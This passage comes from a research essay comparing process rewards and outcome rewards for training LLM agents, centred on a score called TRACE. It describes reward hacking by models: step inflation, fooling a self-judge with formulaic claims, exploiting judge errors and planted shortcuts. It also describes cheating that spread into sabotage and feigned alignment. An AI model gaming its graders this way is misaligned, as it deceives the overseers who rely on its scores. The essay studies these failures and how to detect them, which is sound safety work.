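Liu, Kai and colleagues developed SCALE to fix the critic's poor rankings. Their critic also predicts the probability that the agent will eventually complete the task, and an action gets credit when it raises this probability. For example, if the probability is 0.4 before a search, 0.6 after it and 0.3 after the next page visit, the search raised it by 0.2 and the visit lowered it by 0.3. Each action also gets a share of later changes, and the share is smaller the later the change comes. SCALE adds this credit to the usual advantage, but gives it less weight when the predictions are unreliable and none when they are no better than always predicting the average success rate.

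With a 7-billion-parameter model, SCALE completed 97.4% of tasks in ALFWorld (household chores in a text game), 66.5% in ScienceWorld and 83.8% in the simulated shop WebShop. It beat the best competing method on each by 2.9, 2.2 and 4.1 points. GRPO with outcome rewards reached 77.6%, 49.1% and 66.1%. The percentages are task success rates averaged over three runs.

Step credit can also hurt performance. On BFCL-v4, a tool-use benchmark, the full method scored 51.75. A version without success credit scored 46.25, while one that credited each action only with the immediate change in probability scored 39.75.

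SCALE rewards actions for leading to success, not for how well the agent worked. A guess earns credit if it makes success more likely. SCALE's results therefore support finer feedback, but they are weak grounds for rewarding evidence or efficiency. SCALE cut the average ALFWorld run from 27.6 steps to 19.1 without a separate efficiency term.

*Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses learned step rewards to train agents. A second model learns from pairs of better and worse trajectories, and an action earns a reward if this model assigns it a higher probability than the agent did. Over three random seeds, the agent succeeded in 86.5% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.4% for the same algorithm with outcome rewards alone.

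They also tested ways of combining the two rewards, with one seed per version. Merging the step rewards into the outcome reward before calculating advantages gave 81.3% on WebShop, compared with 76.6% for the outcome reward alone. Calculating the two advantages separately and then adding them gave 89.1%. Combining everything into one score, as TRACE does, may therefore lose part of the benefit.

### An agent that grades its own searches

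da Costa and Souza Filho rewarded whole trajectories, as training on TRACE would. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 4,000 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions need several searches, with five attempts per question. One version of the reward covered only the final answer and the formatting. The other added a rating of the trajectory. An error-free run got 1.0, irrelevant information lowered the rating to 0.7, and misreading a result that contained the answer lowered it to 0.4. Stopping the search too early gave 0.2, and answering from memory gave 0 even if the answer was right. The model in training rated its own trajectories and could see the reference answer while doing so.

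The trajectory reward raised the agent's answer accuracy by up to 5.7 percentage points. With the final-answer reward, 18% of the agent's errors came from exceeding the limit on steps or tokens, apparently because it kept searching without finding anything new. The trajectory reward almost eliminated these errors. However, the gain in accuracy doesn't show whether fewer correct answers came from memory.

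The two agents didn't start from the same model. To make the ratings more consistent, da Costa and Souza Filho first trained the model on 5,000 trajectory ratings by GPT-4.1. Only the agent with the trajectory reward started from this version, and learning to recognise poor searches may have improved that agent's searching before reinforcement learning began. Da Costa and Souza Filho also didn't repeat the full experiments, although preliminary reruns gave similar results.

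After this preparation, the model's ratings still had a typical error of 0.12. That is small compared with the 0.3 difference between a flawless run and one with minor errors, but it is enough to determine the ranking of several equally good correct attempts.

### The closest match to TRACE

The reward in *HaPRL* has the same basic structure as the TRACE utility:

R = correctness × process score.

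In HaPRL, a judge model first compares the answer with the reference. If the answer is correct, another judge rates how well the agent gathered its evidence. Training doesn't change the answer judge, whereas da Costa and Souza Filho's agent graded itself with a model that changed throughout training. The process score is a judge's rating, so HaPRL doesn't test TRACE's formulas for efficiency, grounding and recovery.

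No published work seems to have trained an agent on the full TRACE utility or another complete evaluation score of this kind, although such work may well exist. It is therefore unclear how the efficiency, grounding and robustness terms would affect each other when an agent is trained to raise them all at once.

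## The case for rewarding only the final result

Developers who reward only the final result don't have to decide how much efficiency, grounding and robustness should count. They check whether the agent succeeded, and training reinforces whatever the agent did in its successful attempts.

Their main argument is that a checkable result gives the agent fewer ways to cheat. If the reward for the Utzon question is 1 for the answer "2003" and 0 for anything else, the agent can raise it only by answering "2003" more often. The TRACE utility also depends on the number of actions, on how closely the retrieved text resembles the answer and on an entailment model's estimates. An agent could improve any of these without doing better research. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes step-level rewards and partial credit as imperfect proxies for success that lead the agent to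 pursue the proxy instead of the goal. The paper's reward is 1 if the agent passes every test for a task and 0 otherwise.

Supporters also doubt that designers know the best process in advance. A designer who rewards agreement with a reference sequence, as Abdelaziz and colleagues did, assumes that other routes are worse, and one who penalizes every search assumes that most extra searches are wasteful.

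On this view, the agent should learn good habits without being graded on them if they help it succeed. Suppose the agent tries the Utzon question eight times. Four attempts open with a search and three of them succeed, while four open with a guess and one succeeds. Half of all attempts succeed, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The opening search therefore gets +0.5 on average and the opening guess −0.5, although nobody graded either step. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) cites a proof by Sullivan and Koller that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with an outcome reward contains an implicit process reward. But such averages are reliable only for steps that many attempts share, and a page visit forty turns into a run may occur in only one attempt.

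### DeepSeek's reasons

In work published in January 2025, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with a reward that checked mathematics answers against known solutions and ran code on test cases. The reward gave equal weight to whether the model put its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write longer solutions in which it checked its work and tried alternatives, though the reward didn't score either behavior.

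*DeepSeek-R1* used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether to grade steps or results. The team had observed that such models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the training process. The team also suspected that reasoning patterns defined by humans would limit what the model being trained could discover.

DeepSeek's objection to neural reward models applies to learned graders in general, whether they score the process or the final result. A rule that counts searches is a process reward, but it is not learned, so it is not affected. TRACE uses a language model to check correctness, so the objection also applies to the outcome part of its score. For research agents, this is a reason to prefer questions whose answers a simple program can check.

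### Habits that emerged without a process reward

DeepSeek's model solved problems without using tools. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar approach on an agent in AppWorld, a benchmark in which the agent writes Python code to operate simulated payment, email, shopping and other apps. One task is to remind every roommate who hasn't answered a payment request for 30 days.

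The LOOP study trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 72 tasks from only 24 scenarios, with six attempts per task. The reward was the share of a task's unit tests that the agent passed. These tests check whether the agent made the requested changes, whether it changed anything else, and whether any required answer is correct. LOOP, the training method, compares the rewards of attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by their standard deviation.

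The trained agent completed 71.3% of the normal test tasks, up from 39.2% before training. On harder tasks, some with apps it had never used, it went from 21.0% to 45.7%. OpenAI's much larger o1 model completed 61.9% and 36.7%. The agent's habits on the development tasks also changed:

| Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation look-ups per run | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Execution errors per turn | 0.23 | 0.082 |
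| Frequency of giving up after a failed call | 0.23 | 0.076 |
| Uses of "assuming" and related words per run | 0.68 | 0.024 |
| Uses of "dummy" (for invented passwords and the like) per run | 0.18 | 0.029 |

None of these counts was part of the reward, so the agent had nothing to gain from faking them. They are therefore better evidence of changed habits than they would be if the agent had been trained on them. However, the last two are only word counts, and an agent can make assumptions without writing "assuming".

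The trained agent also continued to use a variety of methods. In 100 runs of one task, it succeeded 98 times, and 94 of those runs had a unique sequence of calls to the apps. A reward for following one reference sequence would have given many of them a lower score.

The agent learned these habits in an environment where it failed without them. Before training, it assumed that the user's roommates were the user's friends on the payment app and reminded the wrong people, so it failed the task. A research agent that guesses "2003", by contrast, succeeds without checking. The AppWorld result is therefore good evidence that outcome rewards can teach an agent to check its assumptions, but only where unchecked assumptions lead to failure.

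The same experiments show how much the training method matters. With the same reward and tasks, the agents' scores on the normal test ranged from 50.8% for PPO with a critic to 71.3% for LOOP, with GRPO at 58.0%. If a process reward beats a single outcome-only baseline, the reason may therefore be that the baseline used a weak training method.

### More attempts instead of more detailed rewards

Many teams that later worked on AppWorld added step-level rewards, example solutions or libraries of skills. Pu and colleagues argue that these additions compensate for poor training, including groups that are often too small to contain both successes and failures. With n independent attempts and a success rate p, the probability of such a mixed group is

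1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent completes a task 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 34% chance of including both successes and failures, and a group of 32 has an 81% chance. At a 10% success rate, all 32 attempts fail only about 3% of the time.

A rare success has a strong effect on training, though, even if it was a lucky guess. If one attempt in 32 succeeds, its advantage is √31, or about 5.6, while each failure gets −0.18.

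Pu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld's 90 training tasks, with 32 attempts at each task before every update. Averaged over four evaluations, it completed 83.2% of the normal test tasks and 66.1% of the harder ones, up from 32.4% and 19.7%. A single run scored 86.9% and 67.6%, which put the agent at the top of the public leaderboard in February 2026. Higher scores have since been reported for systems built around much larger commercial models. The same approach raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, from 31.3% to 47.9%.

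The team also retrained the AppWorld agent with one setting changed at a time. With eight attempts per task instead of 32, it scored 16.4 points lower, partly because it trained on fewer attempts overall. When the reward was the share of tests passed, it scored 1.8 points lower. The team trained each version only once, so the smaller difference could be noise. Partial credit for test results is still an outcome reward, and the team tested no version with a process reward. Their results show how well a small model can do with outcome rewards, but not whether process terms would have helped or hurt.

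Even this team softened the all-or-nothing reward for the software tasks. Attempts that ended without a testable patch got −0.2, while attempts with a wrong patch got 0. The reward still depended only on the result, but the agent could now learn from some groups in which every attempt failed.

The approach also needs many attempts. On AppWorld, it used 90 updates with 2,880 attempts each, or about 259,000 in total. That is feasible with simulated apps and automatic tests, but much harder if every attempt involves dozens of web searches and a judge model.

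### A process reward that kept the agent from finishing

Zhao and colleagues compared outcome and process rewards directly, on film editing. They built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters that can process images, on 716 of the tasks and tested it on the other 81, which come from six different films. The tasks cover four stages of editing:

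- **Content Selection:** pick the shots for part of a trailer from 21 to 36 candidates.
- **Narrative Sequencing:** put shuffled shots in order.
- **Rough Cut:** choose where each shot starts and ends.
- **Fine Cut:** add dialogue, music and transitions, and render the video.

The outcome reward is a score from 0 to 1 for what the agent delivers, and a missing or invalid file scores 0. For the first two types, a program calculates the score by comparing the agent's output with the released trailer. For Rough Cut, the program's score counts for 40% and ratings by Gemini 3.1 Pro count for 60%. For Fine Cut, only Gemini's ratings count.

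The process reward comes from a different judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rates every turn three times. A turn earns +1 for new relevant information, a verified correction or a substantial edit. Routine file operations earn 0, and errors or persistent repetition earn −1. The training program averages the three ratings and compares each turn with the same-numbered turn in the other attempts at the task, with eight attempts in all. It then calculates

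advantage of a turn = outcome advantage + λ × process advantage.

Zhao and colleagues trained one agent with outcome rewards only (λ = 0), one with λ fixed at 0.5, and one with a weight that fades to zero. The fading weight stays at 0.5 through update 20. Between updates 20 and 30, its value at update u is

λ = 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³.

This gives 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. From update 30 until training ends at update 50, the agent learns from the outcome alone.

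| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | All 81 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Fading process weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. By the end of training, the agent made 166 tool calls per run, compared with 52 for the outcome-only agent. It hit a limit on turns or text in 44.1% of its runs, compared with 0.3%. It kept gathering evidence and often never committed to a result. This is a case of step inflation, in which an agent pads its runs with steps that earn reward.

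The rating rules may explain how this happened. Inspecting more footage can bring new information and earn +1, while writing the answer file is routine and earns 0. Suppose that at turn 30 four of the eight attempts inspect more footage and the other four write their answers. With λ at 0.5, the process term adds about 0.47 to the advantage of inspecting and subtracts about 0.47 from the advantage of answering. The outcome advantage can outweigh this, but it is the same for every turn in an attempt, whereas the process term acts directly on the turn where the agent chooses whether to continue or finish.

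Fading the weight prevented most of the damage. On the first three task types, the agent with the fading weight averaged 0.568 and the outcome-only agent averaged 0.559. This difference doesn't show that one reward is better. The gain comes entirely from Narrative Sequencing, which has 15 test tasks, while scores on the other two types fell slightly. Across all 55 tasks in these three types, the total gain is about a third of the full marks for one task.

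Zhao and colleagues also trained each agent only once. They evaluated it four times, which reduces the noise from individual test runs but does not measure how much a second training run would differ. On AppWorld, Chen and colleagues evaluated each trained model five times and report a spread of 1.3 to 4.0 points for the reinforcement learning methods on the 168 normal test tasks. AppWorld is scored differently, but a gap of 0.9 points on 55 tasks could plausibly disappear or reverse with another training run.

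The scores also don't reflect how many turns each agent took. The agent with the fading weight took 52 turns on Narrative Sequencing and 54 on Rough Cut, while the outcome-only agent took 32 and 38. The outcome-only agent also scored slightly higher on Rough Cut.

The Fine Cut results support rewarding the process too. The fading weight raised the score from 0.201 to 0.293, and even the fixed weight helped. Fine Cut has the longest tasks, and the process judge found more bad turns than good ones in the untrained agent's runs. This fits the argument that an agent can't tell from a single number for a long run which steps to repeat. But the Fine Cut result also comes from one training run per reward, and both judges are Gemini models that may share preferences. Zhao and colleagues also chose the fading interval after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, so a developer with a new kind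 of task wouldn't know in advance when to fade the weight.

### What a result leaves out

Critics reply that agents can game outcome checks too. *DeepSeek-R1* reports such a problem from a later stage of training, in which a reward model rated the helpfulness of R1's answers to general questions based only on the final summary, not the reasoning. The team found that longer training on preference rewards from a model may lead to reward hacking, and used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. A reward that ignores the process can therefore still be gamed if a learned grader assigns it.

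Simple scoring programs can also be gamed. In the film-editing study, an agent that selected every candidate shot would score 0.478 on Content Selection without looking at any of them. Rewarding the share of unit tests passed could reward an agent for doing nothing, because some tests only check that it made no unwanted changes.

Process-aware scores usually include an outcome check, so they share these weaknesses. A wrong answer that TRACE's correctness judge accepts also passes the gate. The process terms could still lower the reward for that answer, for instance if it has no evidence behind it, but only if those terms are themselves hard to game.

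A more basic objection is that an outcome reward ignores everything that doesn't change the result. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. Users cared about readable reasoning, which the outcome reward couldn't measure, so for R1 DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This process reward, which a simple rule can calculate, made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. R1 also still reasoned at excessive length on some simple questions.

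The same applies to a research agent's resource use and evidence. Pu and colleagues' agent scored best when allowed 100 turns per task, twice the training limit, and it was not rewarded for using fewer.

Many research tasks also have no checkable result. If a user asks for an overview of the evidence on a medical treatment, there is no stored answer to compare it with. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which dependable rewards are hard to build. Where the team had no reliable signal, it used human-annotated data and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. This objection doesn't favour the TRACE utility, which also needs a stored answer. A developer would need another way to grade open-ended reports, probably a judge model, and would face the risk of reward hacking that led DeepSeek to avoid such models.

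Outcome rewards work best when automatic tests cover nearly everything the user cares about, including side effects, and when careless work usually fails those tests. Groups of attempts must also contain both successes and failures, so the agent must succeed often enough or attempts must be easy enough to run in large numbers. Competition mathematics, software repair with good tests, and operating apps come close to meeting these conditions. Short factual research questions fit less well, because a program can check the answer but not whether the agent found it or guessed it.

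## The case for keeping the score out of training

A process-aware score gives some evidence of whether an agent researched its answer or guessed it. The argument for keeping the score out of training is that it is informative only because the agent has not been trained on it. After training on the score, a high value could come from better research or from gaming the score, and the developer can no longer use the score to tell which.

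This position combines two claims that need different evidence: that training on an imperfect score makes the agent behave worse, and that the score stops being a reliable measure of whether the agent behaves better or worse. An agent can improve while its score becomes less useful as a measure, for instance if the score rises far more than the quality of the research. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, usefully defines this loss as a situation in which the system is failing, the measure looks normal, and no other signal flags the problem. A developer with another good measure therefore loses much less by training on this one.

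### When a proxy is safe to raise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy can never lower the true reward. A policy is a way of behaving, which for a language model means its probabilities for each next token. If J(π) is the average total reward of policy π, two reward functions are hackable when some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

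J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the two rewards rank the pair in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

This condition is much stricter than it looks. Suppose a research agent has three possible policies, with these invented values:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Careful research | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Quick research | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Guessing | 0 | 0 |

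Both rewards rank the three policies in the same order, so they are unhackable on this set. But an agent could research 70% of its questions carefully and guess the rest, which gives it 0.7 on both rewards. This mixture scores higher than quick research on the true reward (where quick research gets 0.6) but lower on the proxy (where it gets 0.8). Training that moves the agent from the mixture to quick research therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

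The proof for agents that can mix policies in this way generalises the example. Quick research is 60% of the way from the worst policy to the best on one scale and 80% on the other. Whenever these two positions differ, a mixture of the worst and best policies that falls between them ranks above quick research on one scale and below it on the other. So a proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, apart from the useless case of a reward that is the same for all policies. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means a policy together with every small change to its action probabilities. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't help, because that set also contains an open set.

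For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, however, there is always a safe proxy that isn't constant and doesn't fully match the true ranking. The nine agents that Chen and colleagues ranked with TRACE are such a set. A score could be safe for choosing among those nine but become hackable once training can adjust an agent's probabilities by small amounts.

The theorem may not fully apply to language-model agents. It covers environments with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action, whereas the TRACE utility depends on the whole trajectory. That is easy to fix by treating the transcript so far as the state and giving the utility as the reward at the end. The number of possible transcripts is finite because runs have a length limit. The bigger problem is the set of policies. A network has far fewer weights than there are possible transcripts,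 so the policies it can represent may not contain an open set, and the theorem doesn't cover all such cases.

Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking, since training may never encounter the pairs of policies that the two rewards rank differently. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their condition too restrictive and starts instead from proxies that correlate with the true reward for the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the agent before training. In the notation of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable if

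J(best policy for the proxy) < J(reference policy),

where J is the true reward. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is whether training on the score would leave the agent worse than it was. Only experiments can answer that for a particular score.

### How far training can go before quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for models that follow written instructions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then trained a language model to score well with a small reward model and checked its answers with the large one. The small model's score is the proxy, and the large model's score, which they call the gold score, is treated as the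 truth.

They plotted the gold score against the distance between the trained model and its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to give that answer than the starting model, and it averages these values over the trained model's answers. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

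R(d) = d (α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at

d\* = exp(α/β − 1),

where it has risen by βd\*. It is back at its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond this point, the formula makes the model worse than it was before training, although the proxy score is still rising.

Random errors in the grader can't explain such a fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

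variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

points of true reward. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. The gains are smaller than they look, but they never become losses. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better and continue to prefer them when they no longer are.

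Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold score's peak. A KL penalty, a common safeguard that deducts reward for moving away from the starting model, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings. In either case, the proxy score doesn't show when to stop. The researchers could locate the peak only because they had kept a better measure, the gold score, out of training.

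Later work found similar patterns. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the same formula fits training methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

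σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit. More data raises it very slowly. With p at 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 16%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge of true quality, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

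None of these experiments involved agents. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make the problem worse, but they tested only single answers. The numbers don't transfer to agents, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. A 10,000-token run reaches a given distance with much smaller changes per token than a 100-token answer. The explanation for the fall applies to any learned grader given unfamiliar text, such as TRACE's entailment model and its judge, though less to a simple count of actions. Gao and colleagues assumed that their models were too weak to manipulate the grader deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that can.

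### BLEU and ROUGE as rewards

Developers of translation and summarisation systems faced the same choice around 2016. BLEU scores a translation by how many of its word sequences also occur in a human translation of the same text. ROUGE does much the same for summaries. Both were standard evaluation scores before developers used them as rewards.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) trained a model to imitate human translations, then refined it with reinforcement learning on sentence-level BLEU scores. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) used ROUGE-L as the reward for summarising news articles. One summariser trained on this reward alone, and another also continued to imitate human summaries. People rated the output in both projects. The table compares these systems with versions that learned only by imitation.

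| System | Metric | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| English–French translation, trained on BLEU | BLEU 40.35 → 41.16 | Quality 4.46 → 4.44 (out of 6) |
| Summaries, trained on ROUGE only | ROUGE-1 38.30 → 41.16 | Readability 6.76 → 4.18, relevance 7.14 → 6.32 (out of 10) |
| Summaries, trained on ROUGE and imitation | ROUGE-1 38.30 → 39.87 | Readability 6.76 → 7.04, relevance 7.14 → 7.45 (out of 10) |

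Raters didn't find Google's translations noticeably better or worse after reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score by 0.81, though that gain may have been too small to notice in 500 examples. The team couldn't tell whether the method improved translations or only BLEU, so it left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on Google's production data.

Training on ROUGE alone made the summaries worse, and they often ended in fragments. One summary of a Formula 1 report got a ROUGE-1 score of 50, compared with about 42 for the imitation-only model, even though it ended with fragments like "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left this system's ROUGE scores out of its results table because the summaries were hard to read.

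The mixed system is the best argument against a complete ban on training with an evaluation score. Its summaries scored higher on ROUGE than the imitation-only model's, and people preferred them too. But the summariser that people rated worst of the three had the highest ROUGE score, so without the human ratings, the developers would have chosen it.

### A judge that learned nothing from being fooled

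A language model that reads the whole answer might seem harder to trick than simple formulas like BLEU and ROUGE. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. After each attempt, the model judged its own solution. It received the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

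Accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the true answers. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer many times, and described it as the only logical conclusion, a kind of claim the judge tended to accept.

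Averaging the verdicts of four judges, including models from other developers, still did not stop accuracy from collapsing, because the model found phrases that most of the judges accepted. Giving the judge the true answers to some of the problems prevented the collapse. Accuracy stayed stable with true answers for 10% of the prompts and declined only slightly with 1%.

Surprisingly, known answers for only 1% of problems were enough. This may be because the advantage calculation subtracted the group's mean reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose the reward is the log of the judge's "Yes" probability, and two attempts at a problem without a known answer get probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90. Their advantages are about ±0.05. If the judge is given the answer and assigns 0.99 to a correct attempt and 0.01 to a wrong one, the advantages are about ±2.3, or 48 times as large. A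 few such problems can therefore outweigh many others. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation and would give ±1 in both cases, so a developer who uses it might need a larger share of known answers, although this wasn't tested.

This kind of collapse is less likely with TRACE's correctness judge, which sees the stored answer on every question. The grounding term has no such safeguard, because nothing in the formula corrects the entailment model's errors. Factuality scores used as rewards could have the same weakness. The result also comes from mathematics problems, which are much shorter than agent runs, and the model had to persuade the judge only about its own writing, not about pages it had retrieved.

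### Telling improvement from gaming

In each of these cases, a second measure exposed the problem. During training, a developer can plot the reward and a held-out measure on the same chart. For the research agent, the held-out measure could be how often human readers find that the cited page supports the answer. If both curves rise, the agent is probably improving. If the reward rises while the held-out measure falls, as in the mathematics experiment, the developer should stop and look at the runs. A flat held-out curve is harder to interpret because the measure may have reached its ceiling or may be too noisy to show a small gain.

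Using a different judge model for the held-out measure catches tricks that work only on the judge in the reward. Some tricks work on many models, though, as the failure of the four-judge average shows. Judges also make many mistakes before anyone trains against them. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs of web agents. When the most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, marked a run as successful, it was right 69.8% of the time. Rule-based checks were right 83.8% of the time when they reported a success, but they recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. The expert labels were imperfect too, as two experts agreed on 89.3% of the runs that both labelled.

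Judges were much less accurate on the process than on success. In a test with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, only about 7% of the runs flagged for possible side effects had them, according to the experts. For agents stuck in repetitive loops, the version with the fewest false alarms was right 92.5% of the time but missed more than four-fifths of the cases. Newer judges are probably better than these 2024 models, but a process-aware score often relies on such judgments about repetition and unnecessary actions.

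In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge passes failed runs as successes. They used customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where a program can check the final state of the database. With ordinary instructions, a 7-billion-parameter judge passed 17.3% of the failed runs (about nine of 52). With instructions refined on runs whose true outcomes were known, it passed 11.5% (about six). The difference is only three runs, and the judge's overall agreement with the true outcomes didn't improve significantly.

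Suppose an agent fails 80% of its tasks and the judge passes 17.3% of the failures. Then almost 14% of all runs are failures that earn full reward. These errors tend to involve particular features, such as a polished confirmation message after a booking that didn't go through. Random errors would be tolerable, but an agent that includes such a message more often will earn more reward, so the judge's error rate will rise during training above the rate measured on ordinary agents.

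Reading runs by hand avoids the judge's errors, and a useful audit needn't be large. If a trick occurs in 5% of runs, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it occurs in 1% of runs, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. Some of the highest-scoring runs are also worth reading, since tricks that raise the score should be most common there. The reader still has to recognise the trick, which is difficult when the page does contain "2003" but the agent never used it.

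Developers can also plant shortcuts and record which models take them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated file system to text games and hid shortcuts in it, such as the solution or a program with an exploitable bug. The software logs every use of a shortcut, so no judge is needed. Across 12 models, the average rate of shortcut use was 17.2%, measured over series of three games in which the model remembered the earlier ones. Models took shortcuts more often in harder games, and explicit instructions not to hack reduced the rate, but not to zero. A developer of research agents could plant a page labelled as the test's answer key and log any visit to it. This would detect agents that open the key, but not those that pad their answers with useless citations.

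### When learned gaming spreads

So far the damage has been limited to the task and the score, but it would be worse if an agent that learned to game one reward also misbehaved elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe evidence that this can happen and suggest that the model learns a general habit of treating the evaluator as separate from the task.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in specially written training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's own training, chosen because such cheating worked there. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage code, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims. Safety training on ordinary conversations improved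 its behaviour in conversations, but some misbehaviour remained in agent tasks. When the instructions during training presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

These conditions limit what the study implies for TRACE. The researchers taught the model about the cheats in advance, and the cheats were blatant, such as making a program exit before its tests could fail. Making one search too few or citing a barely read page is much milder. Nobody seems to have tested whether training on efficiency or grounding terms leads to similar misbehaviour. The study also applies to outcome rewards, since the reward in its coding environments depended on passing tests.

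If gaming spreads, keeping a score out of training is not enough to protect it, because an agent may have learned to cheat on other rewards and then cheat on this score too. Cheating already makes some capability measurements hard to interpret. METR, which tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

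### Training on one version and testing on another

A score kept out of training doesn't directly improve the agent. If TRACE shows that an agent cites pages it never opened, someone still has to change the agent, and a reward is the most direct way to do so. Supporters of a separate measure argue that developers can still use it to choose between training methods, find bugs and decide when to stop training.

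Such choices also tune the agent to the score, but much more weakly. Gao and colleagues give the KL divergence for picking the best of n answers as

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.4 for ten answers and still only about 6 for a thousand. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the model that the previous one produced. Choosing among ten trained agents isn't the same as choosing among ten answers, but the comparison suggests that a score can survive occasional use for selection much longer than thousands of training updates.

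A compromise is to train on one version of the score and test on another. Gao and colleagues' experiments had this structure, with a small reward model for training and a larger one for testing, and the larger one revealed the decline. They also calculated the effect of replacing the training version regularly. If a developer collects new judgments and trains a new reward model for each of k equal stages, the final gold score rises by

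βd ln k.

Using two stages would increase the gain by 69% at the distance where the gain from a single reward model would peak. This assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances can be added together, neither of which was tested.

Using new questions in the test version of the score prevents the agent from memorising answers, and using a new judge model removes tricks that depend on one model's quirks, but neither would correct a flaw in the formula. For example, TRACE gives full marks for robustness on tasks without traps. A test version that kept this rule could still score an unsupported answer from memory above a researched one. A better test would directly check what the training score gets wrong, such as whether the agent opened the cited page before answering.

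## Efficiency terms: less waste or less work

An agent trained on efficiency can make its runs cheaper by no longer repeating fruitless searches, or by skipping searches it needs, such as one that would have revealed a mistake. Both reduce the number of actions, so a developer has to look at accuracy and cost together. This applies even though efficiency looks like the safest part of a process-aware score to train on, since users want cheaper runs for their own sake.

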